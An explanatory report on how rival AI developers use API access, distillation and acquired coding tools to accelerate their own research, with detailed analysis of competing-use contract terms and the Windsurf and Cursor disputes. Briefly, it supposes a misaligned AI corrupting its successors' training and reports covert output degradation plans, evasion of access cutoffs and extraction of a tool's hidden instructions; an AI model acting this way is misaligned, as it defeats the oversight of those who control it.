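# Rival developers using API access and distillation to speed up their own AI research

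## How customers' access to a model can speed up a rival's research

The companies that develop the most capable AI models sell access to them, and some of the customers are competitors. A rival laboratory can use such a model to do engineering work, such as writing the code that will train the laboratory's own next model. It can also use the model as a source of training data, by asking it a million questions and training the next model on the saved answers. Either use may put the laboratory ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

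Customers use a model through an application programming interface (API), which sends their requests over the internet to the provider's computers and returns the answers. The provider keeps the model's weights, the numbers that are produced by training and determine how the model responds. A leading model's weights probably fill a file of several terabytes, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Anyone who copies that file gets the model's capabilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it, and can alter the model at will. An API customer can do none of this, and the provider can monitor the customer's requests, refuse some of them and close the account.

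### Why automated AI research worries people

If a competitor finishes its next AI product a few weeks early, that is a safety question as well as a commercial one, because better AI may speed up AI research.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop at Georgetown University, counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research as automation of that research, whether the system helps a human or does the whole job. It divides the work roughly into engineering and science. Engineers write the code for an experiment, monitor it for crashes, fix bugs and collect data. Scientists form hypotheses, choose which experiments deserve scarce computing power and interpret unexpected results. At the time of the workshop, in July 2025, models were most useful for engineering, which is also the work a customer can most easily hand to a purchased coding tool.

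*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines where this might lead. The group, which includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, describes a loop: AI systems add to the research workforce, the larger workforce builds better AI systems, and those enlarge the workforce again. Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which lowers *r*. If AI systems do all the research, progress slows when *r* is below 1, keeps a steady pace when *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. At those values, progress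 would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, provided nothing else slowed it.

Other constraints may well slow research. Experiments need computing power, and a large training run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. Some tasks may also resist automation and limit the speed of everything else. At the Georgetown workshop, some experts expected rapid progress towards very advanced systems and others expected an early plateau. Toner and colleagues doubted that new data would settle the matter, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, for example, sceptics blame a lack of general intelligence, while their opponents blame poor software tools. Still, the experts broadly agreed that a runaway acceleration is possible and that preparation should start now. The concern has since spread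 within the industry. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

One worry is that faster progress brings every other danger of advanced AI forward and leaves less time for safety research, lawmaking and ordinary adaptation. Chan and colleagues give the example of biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. Another worry is that as humans do less of the research, they lose both the opportunity and the skill to notice faults, and a system with unwanted goals might corrupt the training of its successors. A third is that a developer or state that automates research first could turn a modest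 lead into a decisive one. Checks between states, companies and branches of government depend on no party being able to out-think and outmanoeuvre all the others.

### The hazard inside the developer

People who study these dangers usually look for them inside the company that develops the model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) use the term "internal deployment" for making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable labour, so the first company to automate their work gains a lead, which then helps it pull further ahead. Stix and colleagues call this a "winner takes all" dynamic and expect it to give companies a reason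 to offer outsiders less of their best technology.

The developer does have major advantages that its customers lack. Its staff often work with a new model before the public can, and they know its strengths and weaknesses, so they can tailor tasks to it. One employee of a frontier company told the Georgetown workshop that they had used internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built by hand. The developer also owns or rents enormous computing power. Chan and colleagues calculate that a single frontier developer's present computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at research and if they cost about as much to run as today's do.

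If someone stole a model's weights, the same hazard would arise outside the developer's control. The thief could run as many copies as their chips allow, remove the safeguards and keep improving the model. Developers therefore pay attention both to their own use of a model and to the security of its weights. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic judged the risk from automated research to be very low because its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was not close to doing all the work of its researchers. It named two protections to strengthen as models improve: defences against well-resourced attackers, and methods for detecting dangerous goals in the models themselves.

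### What a customer gets, and what it lacks

A rival with API access can use a developer's model for research without stealing it or working inside the developer. Anthropic expected other frontier developers to be among the users of Opus 4.6. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, released in June, Anthropic said it was concerned about "accelerating other AI developers" whose systems would pose risks similar to those of its own, perhaps without comparable safeguards. It was uncertain how severe that risk was. The statement matters because Anthropic sells access to its models and was describing a risk from paying customers.

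Customers still get a reduced version of what the developer has, and they get it later. Anthropic deployed Opus 4.6 inside the company before releasing it. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*, a small group of partners got the next generation in April 2026 and the general public got a restricted form of it in June, with usage credits for many subscribers soon afterwards. A two-month wait matters little to a rival while progress is steady, but it would matter a great deal if automated research ever squeezed a year's progress into a few weeks, because the model on sale would then be badly out of date. Customer access therefore helps rivals most before any such acceleration, and less and less once the leader is in the middle of one.

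Safeguards further limit the help a rival can get from a model. Fable 5 has classifiers, programs that flag requests on particular topics, including the development of frontier models. This topic covers the systems that feed data into large training runs, the software that spreads a run over many machines, and the design of AI chips. In its own apps, Anthropic sends a flagged request to a less capable model and tells the user. Through the API, the request fails by default, with a reason given. Anthropic had first planned to weaken the answers without telling the user, and the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced the wording of that plan on his blog. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company gave up the secrecy after researchers protested. The company says that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of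 AI development. If so, a rival's engineers can still get help with much of their routine work.

The largest gap is probably computing power. A purchased model can write the code for an experiment, but the rival has to run the experiment, and later the full training run, on its own chips. How much this matters depends on how far experiments limit progress, which Chan and colleagues leave open. If a laboratory already has more good ideas than it has chips to test them on, extra researchers add little, whether human or AI. A laboratory that is short of skilled people gains far more from the same subscription.

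The gain also depends on how good the rival's own models are. A company whose best model matches the one on sale has little reason to buy access, while one that is a year behind may gain a lot. Customer access is therefore more likely to shorten the lead time, the months a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability, than to advance the frontier directly. It could still advance the frontier indirectly if a leader with rivals close behind feels it has to hurry.

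This makes the effect on safety harder to judge than the effect on competition. Faster followers mean less time, and they mean that more companies are doing automated research, some of them perhaps with weaker oversight. But they also mean that power is less concentrated. Chan and colleagues themselves grant that the spread of capabilities could help to preserve checks on power. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose response to the Fable 5 limits Willison quotes, went much further. If a laboratory wants to slow the self-improvement of AI, he argued, it should stop using its own top-ranked model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. The frontier would then "by definition" stand still, and no dangerous imbalance of power would arise. (Howard does not want a slowdown. His complaint was that Anthropic had chosen the reverse of what its stated fears implied.)

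The claim is not true by definition, because followers who use the best model may overtake its developer and so move the frontier. The leader could also keep making progress by older methods. But his point about power is stronger. Limits on customers do not slow the developer that imposes them, so if that developer's own automated research is the main hazard, shutting out rivals leaves the hazard in place and widens the developer's lead.

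### Three uses of a purchased model

A rival can pay for access to a model and use it for research tasks such as writing training code, finding the bug that stopped a run, or analysing results. This work doesn't directly change the rival's own model, but the rival keeps the code and findings after its access ends.

A rival can also use a model's answers for distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The technique itself is legitimate. Google distils its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and academics distil commercial models in their research. Disputes arise when a customer uses a provider's answers to train a competing model, which breaches the terms of the leading US companies. Developers now often use distillation to produce training data in bulk, because good data is hard to find and expensive to make by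 hand. Toner told the Senate that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale. The rival still needs its own training methods, other data and hardware, but it may be able to shorten or skip some phases of development. Unlike the benefit of using a model as hired labour, this gain remains after the provider cuts off access, because the student has already been trained on the answers.

The mildest use is benchmarking, in which a developer puts the same test questions to a competitor's model and its own to learn where its own is behind. Most of the scores for other companies' models in Anthropic's system card come from published results, but Anthropic ran some of the tests itself. Benchmarking passes on little capability, though it can help a laboratory decide where to put its effort. It also lets developers compare how safely their models behave.

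In practice, these uses overlap. According to Toner and colleagues, AI researchers widely use one model to grade another's answers. If a rival buys access to a model for grading and only reads the scores, it is benchmarking. If it then uses the scores to choose which answers its own model should train on, the purchased model is helping to produce training data, though the provider may see exactly the same requests. The disputes of 2025 and 2026, from Anthropic's decision to end OpenAI's access to Claude to the accusations against DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, often depend on which of these things a customer was doing.

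A rival that uses a model for research may also distil it. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued in June that each generation of US models that Chinese developers distil lets them lock in gains, just as AI is nearing the point where it could speed up its own development. If a student model acquired its teacher's skill at research engineering, the rival would have a research model of its own that no provider could switch off. How much of that skill a student can acquire through distillation is much less certain. Toner thought in April that distillation gives Chinese developers at least some benefit but is unlikely to be the main reason they follow so closely behind.

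## Contract terms that forbid building competing models

A laboratory that buys access to a rival's model must accept the rival's terms. These usually include a competing-use clause, which forbids customers from using the model or its answers to build a competing product or model.

The same contracts give customers ownership of the model's outputs. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers own the outputs and receive whatever rights Anthropic has in them, but they may not use them to train a competing model. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, argues that lasting advantage in AI markets comes less from any single output than from the learning that builds up through training and feedback. On that view, it makes sense for a provider to give away its outputs but restrict training on them. Anthropic accepts a similar limit by promising not to train on its commercial customers'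 content.

### What the main providers forbid

Anthropic's clause is one of the broadest. Customers may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service", including by training a competing model. They also may not resell access without approval, reverse engineer the service, or help anyone else do these things. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* contains the same clause, so it still binds a laboratory that goes through Amazon's cloud.

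The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement restricts only the development of models. Customers may not use outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, with two exceptions. They may use outputs to train a model that mainly sorts or classifies data, as long as they do not distribute or sell it, and to customise OpenAI's models through its paid services. (OpenAI updated the agreement in December 2025, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms.) Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid customers from using the service to develop models that compete with it.

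An earlier version of the *Terms of Service* from xAI, which developed the Grok models, barred customers from using the service to help develop anything "similar to or competitive with" it and from distilling the model's behaviour. xAI is now part of SpaceX, and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (October 2026) replaced that wording with a ban on using outputs to train any AI system, competing or not, unless the customer's order form allows it. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, requires customers to get written approval before building a competing product or training any AI model, under its *Enterprise Terms of Service*.

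| Provider | Training on outputs | Building other competing products | Reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Banned for competing models | Banned | Banned |
| OpenAI (May 2025) | Banned for competing models, with two exceptions | No general ban | Banned, including "model extraction" |
| Google | Banned for competing models | No general ban | Banned |
| SpaceXSI | Banned for all AI systems unless the order form allows it | No general ban in the main agreement | Banned under the confidentiality rules |
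| Cognition | Banned for all AI models without written approval | Banned without written approval | Banned |

A contract binds only those who agree to it, so providers hold customers responsible for their users. OpenAI forbids customers to let their users break its rules or to buy or sell API keys. SpaceXSI requires customers to impose terms on their users that protect the company at least as well as its own terms do. Anthropic can ask customers to prove who they are and how they are using the service. But none of these terms bind someone who never agreed to them and trains a model on a collection of Claude's answers found on the internet.

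The usual penalty is loss of access. Anthropic may suspend a customer as soon as it "reasonably believes" that the customer is breaking the clause, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. OpenAI may suspend a customer for any violation but promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice first. SpaceXSI normally allows at least two business days to fix the problem, though it can block individual requests without warning.

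### Applying the clauses to hard examples

If an engineer at a rival laboratory asks Claude to find the bug that keeps crashing a training run, the engineer is using the service to build a competing product. Anthropic forbids this even if none of Claude's text goes into the training data. OpenAI's terms probably forbid the same repair, because the corrected code is an output and the laboratory is using it to develop a model. Google's terms cover any use of Gemini to develop a competing model. SpaceXSI's current terms, unlike the older xAI wording, leave the engineer more room to argue that running a repaired program is different from training a model on an output.

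If the engineer uses a personal subscription, different terms apply. Anthropic's consumer terms ban developing competing products and list developing or training any AI model as an example, which could cover a hobbyist's project as well as a rival's main model. Anthropic may never detect a breach, because a request to fix training code can look much the same whether it comes from a rival laboratory or from a hospital building a tool to read scans.

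A university that wants to train a small model on Claude's answers has to work out what "competing" means. In its help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, Anthropic allows customers to train tools for summarising text, judging its sentiment or sorting it by topic, but forbids training general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended text generation. There is no exemption for universities, so a student's small chatbot appears to be forbidden even if nobody sells it. Anthropic's list of forbidden uses also includes "Using Outputs as training targets for models". Taken literally, that would rule out the sentiment tool as well, because the usual way to build one is to have Claude label examples and train the tool to reproduce the labels. Anthropic presumably does not intend this, but a cautious university lawyer might well refuse to approve such a tool.

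Other providers' terms would not necessarily suit the university better. OpenAI's exception for classifiers ends when the customer distributes the model, and academics often publish their models. The university would then have to argue that its classifier does not compete with OpenAI, which is probably true of most classifiers. SpaceXSI bans training even a classifier unless the order form permits it.

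Benchmarking is safer, since none of the five providers expressly bans evaluation in these clauses. But OpenAI's clause arguably applies once a company uses the scores to choose its own model's training data. SpaceXSI also classes performance information about its services as confidential, which on its face would stop a customer from publishing the scores.

A start-up might build a coding tool on Claude and then sell itself to a rival developer. It may have complied with Anthropic's terms while it was independent, though even that is debatable because Anthropic also sells a coding tool. The terms contain no special rule for a change of owner. The start-up may not transfer its contract to the buyer without consent, but if the buyer acquires the start-up's shares, the start-up usually remains the customer and no transfer takes place. Whether or not there is a transfer, Anthropic can end any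 customer's contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. This issue arose in June 2025, when Anthropic cut back the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement is more favorable to such a buyer. A customer can transfer its contract to whoever acquires substantially all of its business, with 30 days' notice. OpenAI can end the contract early only if the customer fails to fix a serious breach, closes down, or becomes insolvent. These termination rules probably matter more than the competing-use clause to a start-up that expects a rival to buy it.

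### Limits by country and ownership

Anthropic also restricts who may be a customer. It serves only supported countries and regions, which do not include China. Some Chinese companies could still sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere, so in September 2025 Anthropic extended the restriction to ownership. It now refuses any company controlled by owners in an unsupported region, wherever the company operates. This includes any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese technology group therefore cannot use Claude, even for customer service. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data with the state, and that they could distill its models to advance their own AI.

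The other providers' limits are looser. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement restricts use by location and bars people and companies on US sanctions and export lists, but it has no general ownership test. SpaceXSI has one, but it excludes a customer only if someone who owns half or more of it is on a sanctions or export control list, or is based in a country under comprehensive US sanctions, which China is not.

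An ownership rule is much easier to apply than a competing-use clause because Anthropic needs to establish only who owns the customer, not what the customer did with the answers. But the rule also excludes many companies that have no plans to build a model, and it does little to stop a laboratory that gets access through someone else's account.

### Licences that allow distillation

When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it explicitly allowed users to train other models by distilling R1. It published the weights under the MIT licence, a short standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the licensed material. A start-up can therefore openly train a competing model on R1's outputs, which the terms for Claude and GPT forbid.

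Some developers publish a model's weights but still restrict its use in training other models. xAI's licence for Grok 2, for example, forbids using the model or its outputs to train other general-purpose models. Developers who distribute weights have even less practical control than API providers, since they cannot suspend an account and may never see how anyone is using the model. They therefore rely almost entirely on the courts to enforce such a ban.

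Permissive licences also weaken other companies' bans. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If that is true, anyone who distils DeepSeek's R1 may indirectly gain some of what R1 learned from those models without accepting OpenAI's terms.

### Whether a court would enforce the ban

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that a provider could enforce many of these terms. They first argue that text a model wrote by itself probably belongs to no one, because US copyright law protects works by human authors. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to expect this, since both transfer their rights in outputs "if any". Henderson and Lemley conclude that it isn't obvious what these companies sell beyond access to the computing power that produces the answers.

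A provider without copyright can still sue for breach of contract, but federal copyright law may block the claim. Under a doctrine called pre-emption, it overrides state-law claims that would give a company something equivalent to a copyright. Courts disagree about how far the doctrine reaches. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company had collected telephone listings from thousands of directories and sold them on disc, with a licence that limited the consumer edition to non-commercial use. Zeidenberg bought the discs and resold the listings online. The appeals court assumed that the listings had no copyright protection and still enforced the licence, because a contract, unlike a copyright, restricts only the parties to it.

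Other courts have reached the opposite conclusion. Genius, a website that displays song lyrics it doesn't own, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms, and in 2022 a federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law overrode the claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California reached a similar result when X, the social network, sued a company that collected and sold its users' public posts. California is particularly important because its law governs most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts with US customers. Still, a paying API customer has accepted the terms far more clearly than a visitor to a website, and ProCD's reasoning fits that customer quite well. The question is open, and Henderson and Lemley may be right to expect bans on competition to fare worse than bans on harmful uses.

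Even a provider that wins in court may recover little. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and cap either side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a laboratory spent $500,000 on Claude in that period and used the answers to build a product worth $50 million, Anthropic could claim at most $500,000 for breach of contract. OpenAI, by contrast, can claim lost profits from a customer that breaks its restrictions. It has a similar cap, but the cap does not apply to wilful misconduct, which might well include a deliberate campaign to copy a model. SpaceXSI also lifts its cap for wilful misconduct and for breaches of its acceptable use policy.

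A court order telling a customer to stop might help a developer more than damages would. Anthropic and OpenAI send most disputes to private arbitration but can still ask a court for such an order, though it comes late if the student model already exists. The public may learn little from disputes that go to arbitration, and an arbitrator's decision doesn't bind the next court. SpaceXSI instead sends disputes to the courts of Wichita County, Texas.

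Trade secret law might help a provider, because it doesn't depend on copyright and can apply to people who never signed the contract. A model's weights are a good candidate for a trade secret, but an API customer never obtains them. The model's answers are a weaker candidate, because the provider sells them to anyone who pays. US federal law also treats reverse engineering as a lawful way to learn a secret, although a provider could argue that the customer had promised not to do it.

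The best precedent for providers is probably *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), which concerned a database of insurance quotes. Anyone could look up a quote online, and the defendants used a program to collect millions of them. The appeals court ruled that taking so much of the database could be misappropriation of a trade secret even though each quote was public. A provider could make the same argument about millions of answers from its model. But Compulife had compiled its database and kept it secret as a whole, whereas most of a model's answers do not exist until a customer asks for them. The argument is stronger for text that the provider tries to hide, such as a model's full reasoning before it answers.

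Henderson and Lemley also find that computer-crime law and the law against breaking digital locks offer limited help. A paying customer has permission to use the system, so it is hard to call that use hacking. Someone who opens accounts under false names or evades a block is in a weaker position.

Enforcing the terms against a defendant abroad is harder still. China and the United States have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments. Both have joined the New York Convention, under which courts enforce foreign arbitration awards, so a Chinese court may be more likely to enforce an award made in San Francisco than an American judgment. The provider would first have to prove that the laboratory agreed to arbitrate. If the laboratory bought its access from a proxy reseller, a service that resells access through accounts it controls and hides the real user, then the reseller accepted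 the terms, and it may have too little money to be worth suing.

These difficulties probably explain why providers have relied on suspending access. Henderson and Lemley found that users regularly broke the terms, yet as of 2025 no model developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce them. They cite a news report that a prominent researcher left Google because the company had trained on data from OpenAI's GPT-4. Google denied the story, and the researcher later returned. In the best-known sanction against a rival, Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025 without going to court.

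OpenEvidence, a smaller company that sells an AI tool for doctors, did sue a competitor, Pathway Medical, in February 2025, accusing it of tricking the tool into revealing its hidden instructions. OpenEvidence claimed theft of trade secrets and breach of its terms of use. The dispute was about those instructions, not about training a competing model on the tool's ordinary answers.

### The competition-law objection

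Henderson and Lemley think there are good reasons for many of these restrictions to be unenforceable. The restrictions discourage honest research, limit competition and give companies something close to a copyright where the law grants none. They also point out that the developers trained their own models on content taken from other people, mostly without permission, and now want to stop others from doing the same to them. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are harmful and restrict those.

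Anthropic defends its clause by saying that a model trained on Claude's outputs will lack Claude's safety measures, and that Anthropic cannot monitor how anyone uses such a model. It also says that customers who train competing models on Claude's outputs are using Anthropic's investment to undermine its own products.

The safety argument fits the clause poorly. Anthropic bans competitors even if they have excellent safeguards, but permits a classifier without any if it doesn't compete. A rule designed for safety would depend on how capable the new model is and how its developer will control it. The investment argument is better, since developers may spend less on new models if followers can cheaply copy the results. But this is the usual argument for intellectual property, and legislators normally put limits on such rights, including exceptions and an expiry date. The providers' clauses have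 no expiry date, and the only exceptions are those the providers choose to grant.

An entrant that challenged the clauses under competition law would still find it hard to win. California law disfavours contracts that restrain trade, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that courts should weigh the harms and benefits of a restraint between businesses before striking it down. US companies are also largely free to choose their customers. An entrant would probably have to show that the provider has real market power, which is difficult while several companies sell comparable models and DeepSeek lets anyone distil its own. The entrant could point out that switching providers would help it little because the leading ones all impose similar bans. But adopting similar terms independently is not in itself illegal, so the entrant would need evidence that the providers had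 agreed to act together.

The case for the entrant becomes stronger as models do more AI research. At present, a laboratory that obeys Anthropic's clause loses useful engineering help but can hire people instead. If AI systems came to do most of the research, the same clause would let the leading developers deny a new competitor most of the workforce it needs.

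## Windsurf and Cursor, coding tools that rivals moved to buy

Windsurf and Cursor are code editors with AI models built in. A programmer types a request, and the tool picks out the relevant files, adds instructions and sends everything to a model such as Claude. It then shows the programmer the model's changes to accept or reject. The programmer usually pays the tool's maker a subscription, and the maker buys access to the models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. If a rival developer buys the tool's maker, the supplier is then selling to a competitor, and answers from the supplier's model pass through the competitor's software.

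### How Windsurf lost Claude and got it back

In the spring of 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for about $3 billion. OpenAI had not confirmed this, and as Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out, Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May, Windsurf did not get direct access to it, although Cursor and Cognition's Devin did, according to The American Bazaar.

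Soon afterwards Anthropic also cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the older Claude 3.x models. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic gave "less than five days" of notice, according to TechCrunch's *Windsurf says Anthropic is limiting its direct access to Claude AI models*.

Windsurf's users still had some access to Claude, according to the company's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now on the website of its owner, Cognition. Windsurf had some capacity from other companies that host Claude, but not enough to meet demand at such short notice, so it reserved this for paying customers. People on the free plan or a free trial had to use a key from their own Anthropic account. Everyone needed their own key for Claude Sonnet 4. Windsurf also cut its rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to make it a more attractive alternative.

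Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for the capacity, and Mohan said it had wanted to pay for all of it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, explained Anthropic's decision at a TechCrunch event on 5 June. He thought it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, Zeff (2025) reported in *Anthropic co-founder on cutting access to Windsurf*. He wanted to serve customers who would keep working with Anthropic. He also said that computing power was scarce and that more was coming from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

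The shortage was probably real, but it explains only why Anthropic had to turn someone away, not why it chose Windsurf. Kaplan himself gave the reported purchase as the main reason. Windsurf users with personal keys also use Anthropic's computing power, so turning Windsurf away while leaving that route open would have saved capacity only if many users did not bother with it.

Later events also suggest that ownership mattered most. OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed in July 2025, Google hired Mohan and some of his colleagues, and Cognition bought the rest of the company. By 16 July, within days of Cognition's announcement, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic may have had more computing power by then, but the simpler explanation is that OpenAI no longer seemed about to own Windsurf.

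Windsurf had spent about six weeks with limited access to its most popular supplier's models because of a sale that did not happen. A tool maker can do little to prevent this. Anthropic can end a standard contract on 30 days' notice, and a supplier can also ration capacity. European law would not have helped much either, because Europe's cloud-switching rules protect customers who leave a provider but not customers whom a provider drops (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*).

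### What the owner of a coding tool could gain

The most obvious thing a buyer would gain is the record of the models' answers. When a model works on a programming task, it may search files, propose a change, run the tests, read the error message and try again. A tool that stores these sessions holds thousands of examples of how a leading model solves real problems, and a developer could train its own model to imitate them. The tool's users would already have paid for the answers. The competing-use clauses forbid such training, and many business customers also insist that a tool's maker neither store their code nor train on it. But the model's supplier can't see what happens to an answer after it leaves the supplier's computers.

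The tool also records which changes its users accept, reject or rewrite by hand. Each choice is a judgement of the model's work by someone who knows what the code is for. An AI developer could use these judgements in reinforcement learning, where a model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards attempts that score well. *OpenAI's Move to Own IDEs*, investor research from Sacra, argues that whoever controls the IDE (integrated development environment, a code editor with its associated tools) gets "a constant stream of high quality training data from real code changes". A supplier would find it harder to object to the use of this data, because much of it comes from the users. A user's correction of Claude's code is less clear-cut, because it is partly Claude's output.

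A lab that bought a coding tool could also have its own engineers use it. They would get rival models at the price the tool's maker had negotiated, and the supplier might see only the tool's account, not the lab using it.

All of this was only a possibility in Windsurf's case. Kaplan reportedly objected to having OpenAI as a customer, but he did not accuse it of wanting Windsurf's logs. If logs had been his main worry, leaving the personal-key route open would have made little sense, since the answers would still have appeared inside Windsurf's software. The allegations involving Cursor went further.

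### xAI's engineers and Claude

Engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were using Claude through Cursor well before Musk's companies owned it. In January 2026 they found that Claude had stopped responding. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told staff in a memo that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing a new policy for "all its major competitors". The memo, which the journalist Kylie Robison obtained, appears in VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*. Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding* quotes Wu as writing, "We will get a hit on productivity." But he thought the loss would push xAI to develop its own coding models.

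Wu's remark is useful evidence because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate xAI's dependence on a competitor. But it does not quantify the loss, and it concerns ordinary engineering help, not training data. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* infers that Anthropic probably acted to stop xAI from distilling Claude while xAI tried to improve Grok's coding.

A later report made that suspicion look more reasonable. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs*, which summarises an investigation by The Information, xAI had trained its coding model directly on Claude's outputs for months. After Anthropic ended official access in January, xAI's engineers reportedly continued through personal accounts and Blackbox AI, an intermediary service. The Information based its account on six people involved with the work.

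If the report is right, xAI used a rival's model for its own work and trained on the model's answers, the two practices that worry suppliers most. But it didn't need to own a coding tool to do either. In its summary, The Decoder doesn't trace the training data to Cursor's logs, and the two routes it names for the period after January were open to any paying customer.

Ownership could still affect enforcement. Wu's memo suggests that Cursor knew about Anthropic's policy and was at least willing to explain it to a customer. As an independent company that depended on Claude, Cursor had good reason to cooperate. Once SpaceX owned it, enforcing the same policy would have meant blocking its parent company's engineers.

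### Cursor under SpaceX

SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026. In April, SpaceX and Cursor announced a technical partnership and said SpaceX might buy Cursor. xAI's top lawyer, James Burnham, then told staff to limit their contact with Cursor's employees to what the partnership required, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Warns Staffers to Limit Contact With Cursor Employees* (2026). The likely reason is competition law, which generally requires merging companies to operate separately until the deal closes.

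In July, SpaceX's AI division released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). The purchase closed a month later, so a laboratory can get a tool maker's help with training before it owns the company. If Cursor supplied its users' choices and corrections, that would be the gain Sacra describes. Supplying stored answers from Claude or GPT would probably breach the suppliers' terms, but the reports of the release and of the later dispute do not allege that Cursor did this.

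SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August, paying in shares and valuing Cursor at $60 billion. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its next model, Astra, at all. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that its custom contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control, and that it had chosen the latest date allowed so that developers could keep access for as long as possible.

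Anthropic did the opposite. According to The State of AI, a commentary site, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said within hours that the company would provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, which a rival had bought. The site contrasted this with Windsurf, which Anthropic had dropped in 2025 because a rival might buy it.

OpenAI then reversed its decision. It extended the November deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed Cursor "Grok Build" two days earlier. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the agreement strengthens the protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs, and that OpenAI credited "technical progress" by the two teams. If the new protections are only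 another promise not to train on the outputs, they add little, since OpenAI's ordinary terms already forbid that. A technical barrier between Grok Build's logs and the people who train Grok would add much more, especially if OpenAI could verify it.

Claude also remains available. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) lists models from Anthropic, Google and several open-weight developers in the version of Grok Build that runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) that this version can also import settings from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, and continue old sessions from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. This makes it easier for programmers to switch tools. Records of Claude's work can therefore reach SpaceX's software even when the programmer bought that work directly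 from Anthropic, and cutting off Grok Build's access to Claude would not prevent this.

### Whether the suppliers were worried about safety

Kaplan gave commercial reasons for the Windsurf decision. He said that Anthropic wanted lasting customers, that computing power was scarce, and that it would be odd to sell to a competitor. In his reported remarks, he did not mention any danger from OpenAI having access to Claude.

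OpenAI's reasons for leaving Cursor were mostly about trust. It said that after Musk bought Twitter, the company broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. According to The Decoder, he told the court that xAI had "partially" used OpenAI's models to train Grok and called this standard in the industry. OpenAI also said it relies on custom contracts with large partners partly to ensure "safety at scale", and that it had a new level of accountability for how customers used Astra because AI had become more capable. Astra's name in the statement linked to a page on critical cyber capabilities, so OpenAI was probably thinking of hacking. It did not argue that SpaceX might use Astra to speed up AI research.

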